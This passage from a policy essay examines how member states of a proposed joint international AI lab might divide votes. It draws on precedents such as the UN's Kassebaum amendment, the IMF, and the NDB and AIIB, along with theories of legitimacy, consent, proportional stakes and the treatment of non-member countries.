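The value of control also depends on how much the members can decide. Druschke and Nievas compared lending to developing countries with those countries' ties to the most powerful members. Among countries of similar GDP and population, military allies of a G7 member got about 80% more from the World Bank's main lending arm and about 177% more from the IMF, both of which use weighted votes. They found no such pattern at the United Nations, or at the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, which also has weighted votes but allocates its money mostly by formula.

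Druschke and Nievas warn against reading this as proof of causation, and the link weakens when they follow the same country over time. If the link is causal, fixing members' access to the lab's models in the treaty would make votes less valuable. This would protect small members but make large ones less willing to pay for votes.

### The Kassebaum amendment

The clearest attempt by a large payer to get weighted votes in an organisation with equal voting was by the US at the United Nations. In the early 1980s the US paid 25% of the regular budget and had one vote in the General Assembly. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, complained that countries paying more than 85% of the budget regularly voted against it, but countries paying less than 10% could pass it anyway.

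In 1985 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum, which had passed by 71 votes to 13 according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United Nations Continues to Duck Needed Reforms*. From fiscal year 1987, it capped American payments at 20% of the budget of the UN and of each of its specialised agencies, unless they gave members votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions.

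*Implications of Reductions in U.S. Funding*, a 1986 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that the US would withhold about $79 million in 1987, a little under a fifth of what it owed to the UN and its affiliated agencies before adjustments. The UN itself would lose $42 million and the World Health Organization $14 million.

It was a crude way to seek influence. The WHO planned to cut all its regions and headquarters in proportion, and the US had never set priorities there, so American officials could not tell whether programmes they liked would suffer. State Department officials also told GAO that weighted voting had little chance, since most of the agencies would have to amend their constitutions. They hoped instead that budget reforms would give large donors more influence.

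One critic at the time, in *Unnecessary UN-Bashing Should Stop*, called weighted voting on the budget an "impossible dream" and pointed out that the formula for dividing the costs had been designed mainly at Washington's request. By September 1986, before the UN had agreed to anything, the State Department was planning to lobby Congress to restore part of the cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. to Lobby Congress for U.N. Budget*.

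The General Assembly responded on 19 December 1986 without changing anyone's votes. It asked the budget committee to make every effort to reach the "broadest possible agreement" before sending its recommendations to the Assembly. The secretary-general would present an outline of each budget a year early, set aside a fixed fund for additions, and cut staff posts by 15% within three years. The UN's legal counsel confirmed that the Charter's voting rules still applied. According to the UN's own account, the reform was made because the large contributors had to agree to the budget but had very little chance of winning a vote.

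In practice this gave the US something close to a veto. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that President Reagan welcomed the reform as a historic step. In 1988 the Assembly adopted both its budget outline and its revised budget without a vote. Congress replaced the 20% limit with a schedule that released part of the money only when the president certified progress, including on consensus. Reagan certified this in September 1988, but the US still took years to pay off its debts. In 2000 the Assembly cut the American share from 25% to 22%, after Congress had made payment of some arrears conditional on the cut.

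The informal veto lasted about 20 years. *Congress Should Withhold Funding for Spendthrift U.N.* (Schaefer 2008) describes how developing countries forced a vote on management reforms in April 2006 and won it by 108 to 50. In December 2007 the Assembly passed a $4.17 billion budget by 142 votes to 1, with only the US voting against it. Schaefer was writing for the Heritage Foundation, which was campaigning to withhold American money again, but the votes are on the public record. He also concedes that consensus had protected outdated programmes, because any one member could defend them.

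The amendment was probably a major cause of the 1986 reform, since the UN was already short of cash, but it wasn't the only one. The US was also cutting its payments for other reasons, and other large contributors wanted smaller budgets too. The episode shows that a large contributor with one vote can still gain a lot by withholding money, and that an informal concession lasts only as long as the majority respects it.

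The UN could survive late payments by freezing posts and delaying projects. A joint AI lab that lost a fifth of its money in the middle of a training run might get little use out of the rest. This is a good reason to settle the large contributors' influence before they sign.

### Why equal votes cost the UN so little

Druschke and Nievas cite the UN as evidence against the common claim that large contributors will take part only if they get more votes. Nearly every rich country belongs to the UN, and over the past 50 years rich countries' dues have risen as a share of GDP while those of the poorest have fallen. At the IMF, by contrast, one percentage point of the votes costs the poorest fifth of the world's population about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs the richest fifth.

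In 1989, the ten poorest countries paid the UN a share of their GDP about 17 times as large as the G7's, because every member had to pay at least 0.01% of the budget. Equal voting helped small states press for a lower minimum, and in 1998 the members cut it to 0.001%.

UN dues are compulsory and small. Dues to the whole UN system come to no more than about 0.03% of GDP in any income group. Leicht's plan for a lab would cost about $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.5% of the combined GDP of the seven member countries in the lab without the US or China. Governments that accept one vote each over UN dues may not accept it over a share of GDP more than 15 times as large.

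### Earmarking money instead of weighting votes

Large payers can also protect themselves by restricting how an organisation spends their money. Graham and Serdaru (2020), in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, argue that funding rules matter as much as weighted votes to powerful states that want control. They study international climate finance and treat permission to earmark contributions for particular uses as a substitute for weighted voting. Being outvoted matters less to a donor if other members can't redirect its money.

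By the same logic, Schaefer proposes that Congress demand either weighted votes on the UN budget or voluntary funding instead of compulsory dues for most UN activities. ESA's optional programmes work in a similar way.

Earmarking leaves staff less time for the work itself, because they have to raise money from each donor and report back to it. It also leaves dull projects short of money while popular ones get plenty, and in an AI lab the dull ones could include security and safety testing. A member might happily pay for a model that speaks its language but not for a team that looks for problems that could delay a release.

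In a joint lab, earmarks would suit work surrounding the model better than the shared training run. The lab could let members earmark money for such work if they also pay their full share of a common budget for training, security and testing. Large members would still want some protection for their money in that budget, so earmarks would reduce the argument over votes but not end it.

### Two banks with different rules

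Two development banks allow a rough comparison of equal and contribution-weighted voting. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank (NDB) in 2014 with equal capital and equal votes. In 2015 China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), where votes mostly follow capital. China has 26.1% of the AIIB's votes, which Druschke and Nievas describe as a de facto veto over major decisions.

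| | NDB | AIIB |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 5 | 57 |
| Members by the mid-2020s | About 10 | 100 or more |
| Authorised capital | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Capital that members had subscribed by 2024 | Just over half | Nearly all |
| China's subscription | $10 billion | About $30 billion |

China subscribed about three times as much to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where a larger subscription brought more votes, as to the New Development Bank (NDB), where the founders had equal shares and votes. China couldn't subscribe more at the NDB without ending that equality, so each founder's subscription had to be an amount that South Africa could also promise. That amount, $10 billion, was between 2% and 3% of South Africa's GDP at the time and about 0.1% of China's. At both banks, members pay in only about a fifth of their subscribed capital and promise the rest in case of an emergency.

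Neither bank's authorised capital has grown much, so the difference lies mainly in how much of it members were willing to take up and in how many countries joined. The AIIB is well ahead on both, but its voting rule doesn't explain the whole lead. The AIIB sought members around the world from the start, while the NDB began with five. Since 2022 the NDB has also faced the effects of Western sanctions on Russia, one of its largest shareholders.

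CERN gives its member states equal votes but charges them very different amounts, so its budget doesn't depend on what its poorest member can afford. A lab that copied the New Development Bank (NDB) and charged every member the same would have to choose between a small budget and a membership of only rich countries.

The AIIB also shows that some rich countries will join without much power. Forethought notes that the UK has around 3% of the AIIB's votes and the Netherlands around 1%. It concludes tentatively that weighted voting would be feasible among Western allies, but adds that states may accept it only in lending institutions. Members of a bank can expect most of their capital back, and being outvoted there is less risky than being outvoted in a lab whose majority could release a dangerous model.

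### Could a state buy control of the lab?

If votes are weighted by contribution, the state that most wants control will tend to pay the most. This may be tolerable at a development bank. At an AI lab, a government might value control so highly because it planned to use the models against its neighbours, and it could get more votes by paying more.

Suppose control is worth $60 billion to A and $20 billion each to B and C, and all three care only about votes. In the model, A would pay about $12.2 billion and the other two about $2.4 billion each, which would give A 71% of the votes. A would then control the lab under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule, and B and C would have no reason to match its contribution.

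A cap on each member's share of the votes would prevent this, but it could also reduce the lab's funding. If no member could have more than 40% of the votes, and B and C paid the same as before, A would reach the cap after paying about $3.3 billion. Its other $9 billion would buy no additional votes. Unless A had another reason to pay that $9 billion, the lab would lose more than half of its money.

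Non-voting equity could give A a reason to contribute above the cap. A could buy a share of the lab's profits, or more computing time, without buying more votes. MacAskill's plan already lets companies and individuals buy non-voting equity, and extending this to countries above a cap would be easy. Equity would raise less money if the lab were expected to make a loss, so governments might value extra computing time more than a share of the profits.

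Another answer is to charge a member more for each additional vote it buys. Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting, in which the total price rises with the square of the number of votes, so 10 votes cost 100 times as much as one. They admit that it may be too new or unusual to adopt soon. A lab could use a cruder version that bases each member's votes on the square root of its total payments. With the payments above, A's share of the votes would fall from 71% to 53%, still a majority but less than two-thirds.

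A state could get around either rule by secretly paying its allies' contributions. If A did this for two small allies, their votes would appear independent and A would stay below its cap. The treaty would need to forbid this and let auditors trace where contributions came from, though favours granted elsewhere, such as a trade deal, would be harder to detect. Requiring a majority of states as well as a majority of contributions would help, because A would then need to win over several governments instead of one or two.

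Caps and non-voting equity also leave a large payer able to withhold money as leverage, as the US did at the UN. If A supplied most of the lab's money, mostly through shares without votes, it could still threaten to withhold its payment for the next training run. The lab could reduce this risk by collecting the money for each run before it starts, and by making members that leave forfeit their contributions, as Leicht proposes. It could also limit the share of the budget that any one state provides, including through non-voting shares, but it would then have to find other states willing to pay the difference.

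## Which division of votes is legitimate

A voting rule that raises enough money for a joint AI lab can still be unfair to people the lab affects. A division of votes can be legitimate in two senses, which Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to make rules and try to get others to follow them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right.

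A council that hid its worst decisions might keep the public's trust without deserving it, and a fair council might lose that trust after a scandal it hadn't caused. The lab would need both kinds of legitimacy, deserving trust and having it, because elected governments find it hard to keep paying for a body that their voters reject.

Suppose the council votes to publish a model over Canada's objection. If the council has moral legitimacy, meaning the right to decide, Canada has a reason to accept the decision whether or not it was a good one. That right depends partly on how the treaty divides the votes.

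Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree too much about justice for any institution to satisfy everyone, and making the world more just requires supporting imperfect institutions. A lab therefore needs a division of votes that people with different ideas of fairness can accept, even if none of them thinks it is the fairest.

### Equal states and equal persons

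*Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring dispute in international organisations, in which rich states ask for more power because they pay more and poor states appeal to the equality of sovereign states. Equality between people, which neither side invokes, can require a division of votes that differs from both sides' proposals.

Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, gives good reasons to build an international body out of states. He argues that states are still the most effective way of making power answerable to people, and that democratic states can represent their citizens abroad. But these are better reasons for acting through states than for giving them equal votes. Christiano thinks fair negotiation requires states to have equal bargaining power, or at least power proportional to their population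 and major stakes.

In the seven-member lab without the US or China, equal votes would make each Canadian count for about 36 times as much as each Indian. Allocating votes by population would remove that inequality but give India 77% of the votes, so its government could overrule the other six on everything. Penrose's square-root rule is meant to equalise citizens' influence, but it relies on an unrealistic model of how they vote.

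Population voting also assumes that governments speak for their people. Buchanan and Keohane point out that many states are undemocratic or abuse their citizens, and so have no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. If a lab gave a dictatorship votes in proportion to its population, the dictator would cast them. Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that worldwide democracy is possible in the foreseeable future, because there is no global public that regularly debates shared problems.

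Schwartzberg (2004) proposes a compromise for the United Nations, which had 191 members at the time. Each state's share of the votes would be the average of its shares of world population, budget contributions and membership. The US would have 9.1% of the votes, China 7.7%, India 6.0% and the smallest states 0.17% each. The 33 countries that would gain voting share contain about 79% of the world's people and pay 92% of the UN's budget, but the other 158 would have little reason to vote for the change.

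If GDP is the proxy for contributions, the same average would give India 36% of the votes in the seven-country lab and the US 38% in the lab with its eight allies. Each could block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority, but neither could pass anything alone. Weighting the three shares equally is arbitrary, but it limits the damage if one of them turns out to be a bad basis for votes.

### Votes as a reward for payment

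The usual defence of contribution-weighted voting is that those who pay should decide. Druschke and Nievas reply that democracies reject this idea at home, where people pay taxes according to their means but have one vote each. Sweden did weight votes by taxes, property and income between 1865 and 1911, and in some municipalities a single voter had more than half the votes. Druschke and Nievas see the IMF as a modern version of this system, in which a citizen of a rich country has about 14 times as much voting power as a citizen of a poorer one. Developing countries have long objected to their shares at the IMF.

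The comparison with taxpayers is imperfect. Most people are born into the state that taxes them, whereas a government can decide to spend its AI budget elsewhere and has to explain to its own voters where the money went. These differences give a large contributor a real claim to influence over the lab's spending, but a much weaker claim to decide whether the lab should publish a model that could harm people in countries that paid nothing.

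Payments reflect wealth as well as commitment. Suppose India and Canada each gave the lab 0.5% of their GDP. India would pay about $23 billion, or $15 a person, and Canada about $12 billion, or $295 a person. If votes followed payments, each Canadian would have about 19 times the voting weight of each Indian, although both countries gave the same share of GDP.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) suggest in *Democracy and Proportionality* that countries that denied the vote to people without property did so partly because they thought political decisions concerned only taxpayers. Payment served as a measure of who had something at stake. It is still a reasonably good measure in a company, where shareholders can lose what they invested, but a bad one in an AI lab, because the harm from a model doesn't fall on countries in proportion to what they paid.

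### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes," using stakes directly rather than a substitute for them. A person's stake is how much their interests depend on which option wins, regardless of how strongly they feel about the decision. Under their proposal, everyone with a stake gets some power, and no one else gets a formal say.

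They argue that giving people power in proportion to their stakes respects them more than equal power does. If a whole country votes on a village's local affairs, everyone has an equal vote, but the villagers have little control over their own lives. On this view, equal votes are right in national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal.

Their other argument is mathematical. Suppose a lab with seven members has to choose between publishing a model and keeping it private. Publication would be worth $2 billion to each of five members and would cost each of the other two $8 billion. With equal votes, the lab publishes by five to two, and the group loses $6 billion overall. If each member has one vote per billion dollars at stake, the vote is 16 to 10 against publishing. Under this rule, the side with more to gain or lose always has more votes, so the outcome with the larger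 total benefit wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human wellbeing instead of money, and their version can give extra weight to people who are badly off.

This result holds only if everyone votes in their own interest and gains and losses are comparable between people. It also needs new weights for every pair of options, which would be unworkable in a treaty.

Azrieli and Kim (2014) show in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* that, among the rules that give no voter a reason to misreport its wishes, a weighted majority with weights fixed in advance produces the highest total welfare. Each voter's weight is the amount it can expect to gain when its preferred option wins. The result assumes that there are two options, that each voter privately knows what it would gain from each, that one voter's gains reveal nothing about another's, and that voters can't pay each other.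 Azrieli (2015) adds that giving everyone one vote loses more welfare as stakes become more unequal.

A joint AI lab breaks most of these assumptions. Its council would often have several options, such as publishing now, waiting six months or giving access only to hospitals, and members would trade favours. The biggest problem is that their gains would be linked, since a model that helps criminals attack hospitals in France will probably help them in Japan too. On such questions members may differ less in their interests than in their estimates of the danger, and a formula based on interests won't show whose estimate is right.

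Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better-informed voters might have more power where everyone shares the same interests. Where interests differ, they want experts to influence the result by persuading others, not by having extra votes. A lab could follow this by requiring a public report from its safety researchers before the council votes on a release.

Nobody has a good way to measure the weights either. A country that wanted more votes would exaggerate its exposure to AI risks, and exposure, unlike a donated chip, has no market price for an auditor to check. Supporters of weighting votes also disagree about the method. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, defend the idea but argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method faces serious objections.

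### A state that pays nothing

Imagine a country, Z, with 50 million people, no AI industry and no money to spare. Its hospitals and banks run on old software, so it would suffer badly if a published model made cyberattacks easier. If Z joined the seven-country lab, its votes would depend on the principle as follows:

| Principle | Z's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Equality of states | 12.5% on everything |
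| Equality of persons | 2.6% on everything |
| Reward for contribution | None |
| Influence in proportion to stakes | Large on releasing models, close to zero on the budget |

Weighting votes by contribution gives the worst result, because Z is too poor to have a say over a danger to its own hospitals. The other members face some of the same dangers and would be careful about those on everyone's behalf, but a rich member with modern software might reasonably accept a risk that would be disastrous for Z. Equal votes protect Z a little on releases, but they also give it one vote in eight on how to spend money it didn't provide.

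Z might not vote for caution, because a free model that anyone can download might be worth more to Z than to countries that can afford to pay for access. This is a good reason to let Z vote instead of leaving the other members to guess what it wants. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note more generally that people may know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option that person would choose.

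Under this principle, vote shares would also change with the decision. If a model could cause a catastrophe everywhere, each person's stake would be about the same, so votes would follow population. On the annual budget, the countries that pay would have the most at stake, so votes would roughly follow contributions. EUMETSAT and EuroHPC already use different rules for different decisions, so a treaty that did this would not be unusual. Most decisions fall between these two cases, and for them the principle gives little guidance on the exact vote shares.

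### Does joining count as consent?

A large contributor can reply that fairness is irrelevant because every member signed the treaty. Consent does matter, since Canada has a better reason to accept a lost vote if it agreed to the voting rule than if others imposed it.

But agreement means less when refusing would do a state great harm. Buchanan and Keohane say that a weak democracy's membership of the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary", since staying out would seriously damage it. The pressure to join a US-led AI lab could be stronger. MacAskill warns in a note for Forethought that countries without a share in the project risk "total disempowerment" at worst, and under the plan, countries that neither joined nor stopped training the most advanced models would lose access to AI-related trade. Countries that stayed out but stopped training those models would keep that access, get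 cheap but restricted use of the project's models, and receive a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms make refusal less harmful, though a country that accepted them would still have to give up developing advanced AI.

Christiano therefore asks for fair negotiations as well as voluntary ones, and suggests two partial remedies for unequal bargaining power. The first is to negotiate at open conferences, because rich states don't like to be seen exploiting poor ones. The second is for poor states to bargain together, as workers do in a trade union. MacAskill's plan for the allies to form a coalition before they approach Washington would work in a similar way, but it would help only the allies, because countries that joined later would get a finished treaty to accept or decline.

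Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that freedom to leave makes up for an unfair start. They compare that argument to defending a tyrannical boss on the grounds that the staff can resign. They think leaving can replace a vote mainly in large, anonymous groups, and that in small ones it works better as a threat that makes others listen. A council of seven or nine states is small, and making departing members forfeit their money, as Leicht proposes, would also weaken the threat. Forfeiture would keep the lab funded, but it would make members' consent a weaker defence of its voting rule.

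Requiring every state's consent would be no better, because it would let any dictatorship deny an institution its legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane add that powerful states usually endanger weak ones more when they act outside institutions than inside them. They propose a presumption that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, and mention that members could periodically reaffirm the treaty.

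MacAskill's draft treaty is similarly temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat's members also replaced temporary rules with permanent ones, but by then the American lead in satellites was shrinking. If AGI were as powerful as MacAskill expects, the lab might have made its most important decisions before the new talks began, and the US might be in a stronger position than ever.

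Christiano also limits the right to refuse. A state may decline an agreement if it reasonably doubts that the agreement would work, but not if it only wants to benefit from the efforts of others. By this standard, a government could decline to join a joint AI lab because it thought such a lab was a poor way to make AI safe. Ignoring a widely accepted safety limit while everyone else kept to it would be harder to justify.

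### People in countries that are not members

The nine founders in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's population, and the seven members of the other lab have about 23%. MacAskill's plan would let other countries buy voting equity and give some equity to every country in good standing, though it is unclear whether the latter would carry votes. People outside the founding countries would therefore have a small say at most, even on decisions that could harm them. In the seven-country lab, outsiders would have no vote unless their countries joined. MacAskill calls the choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust" to most people in the world.

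Democratic members won't necessarily look after outsiders. Buchanan and Keohane note that elected governments answer to their own citizens, so an institution that answers to rich democracies may work against the world's poorest people. Christiano is more hopeful and thinks voters can care about foreigners, as some protesters against the Vietnam War did. But he agrees that rich democracies have repeatedly missed their own targets for development aid and carbon emissions. That record is a poor basis for trusting them to protect people who can't vote in their elections.

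Outsiders have a stronger claim to protection from harm than to a share of the benefits. Buchanan and Keohane's minimum condition for legitimacy is that an institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, such as the right to physical security. They also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution must provide something because it has the money and nobody else is providing it. A lab that shared its models only with its members might be selfish, but that alone wouldn't make it illegitimate. Knowingly publishing a model that made it easy to attack foreign hospitals would be much harder to defend.

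Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle would give every affected person some power. They also suggest that trustees vote for people who can't represent themselves, such as future generations. Non-member governments can represent themselves, so a lab could let them elect a few delegates who vote only on whether to release models. The members would probably resist, partly because those delegates would learn secrets about unreleased models.

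Giving outsiders information would be easier than giving them votes. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, welcomes the first assessment by the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers set up by all 193 UN member states, and wants governments to build on open, international science of this kind. A lab could show its safety tests to such a panel before each release. Outsiders could then object in time, though the lab's council could still ignore them.

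### What surveys measure

Surveys can show which voting rules people accept, but this is evidence only of sociological legitimacy. Forethought's overview of voting structures cites a survey of international organisations' staff by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), which covered legitimacy and problem-solving. According to Forethought, respondents saw regional bodies as more legitimate than global ones, and gave better ratings to bodies that let non-state groups take part and whose diplomats deliberate. None of the legitimacy factors Forethought lists is a voting rule, so insiders may care more about how a council discusses a decision than about how it counts votes. Their views are weak evidence of what the public or non-members would accept. The overview also lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting, but that claim comes from theory, not the survey.

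For *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022), Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera surveyed 7,610 people online in 2019 in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the US. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and region. Respondents chose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine ways, including how votes were distributed among countries, who had a veto and how large a majority a decision needed (the design is described in Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*). Varying these features at the same time let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

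The results on vetoes are the most relevant to a lab with one dominant member. Ghassim's summary for the University of Oxford reports that people in China, Russia and the US, which have vetoes on the Security Council, wanted to keep them. People in the other three countries were significantly less supportive of this, but both groups supported giving vetoes to other important countries too. The least popular option in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on states that accept them.

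So the public in these countries seems willing to accept unequal power between states and decisions that bind outvoted states. But Ghassim and colleagues found that people's preferences also depended on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. An American majority in favour of an American veto is weak evidence that the veto is fair, and it doesn't show that Argentines would accept it.

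Support for stronger global institutions extends beyond these six countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* reports on an experiment with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. Large majorities in various countries supported a democratic world government to deal with global problems such as climate change. The US was the exception, with no majority for any version of world government.

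None of these respondents was choosing the rules for an AI lab. A lab's member states have to fund it, protect its secrets and decide whether to release its models, whereas respondents in the UN experiment chose between packages without bearing any consequences. The experiment took place in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. Answers about a hypothetical council don't show whether people would still support a real one after it had outvoted their government.

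### If the leading state stays out

MacAskill's case for a US majority rests on a broader argument that even a perfectly fair lab is useless if the strongest developer stays outside it. The lab's members could vote against releasing a dangerous model, but an American company could still release one. The members would then face the same risks as before while also paying for the lab.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that an international institution can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even if it is neither democratic nor the result of a fair agreement. On this view, a lab in which the United States held a majority of votes could have some legitimacy if it made people safer than they would otherwise be.

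A joint lab without the US could protect its members from losing access to American models, which is mainly what Abecassis and colleagues want from such a lab. It would do much less about dangerous models built elsewhere, so the claim that it would protect nobody is mostly right about those models but too strong overall.

An American-controlled lab might not restrain the US. MacAskill expects most of the benefit of an international project to come from two things, a monopoly on developing AGI and limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. If the US could win every vote, only the monopoly would be left. The allies might then be better off outside the project, because they would have stopped training their own most advanced models in return for seats that gave them no power to block decisions, and their membership would make the project look more legitimate than it was.

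Much therefore depends on whether the allies can block the decisions they have most reason to fear. Under the main text of MacAskill's plan, any four of the eight could stop a release, while under the draft treaty all eight together could not. Lefkowitz's argument might apply to the first version, because it could plausibly make the allies safer than an American project without them, but it is hard to see how the argument could apply to the second.

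Giving the US more votes might not persuade it to join, since it stayed out of the seabed treaty even after winning strong voting protections. Allies who accepted an American majority in advance could end up with an unfair treaty and no American membership. They could avoid this by making the larger American share of votes take effect only after the US had ratified the treaty and paid its first contribution.
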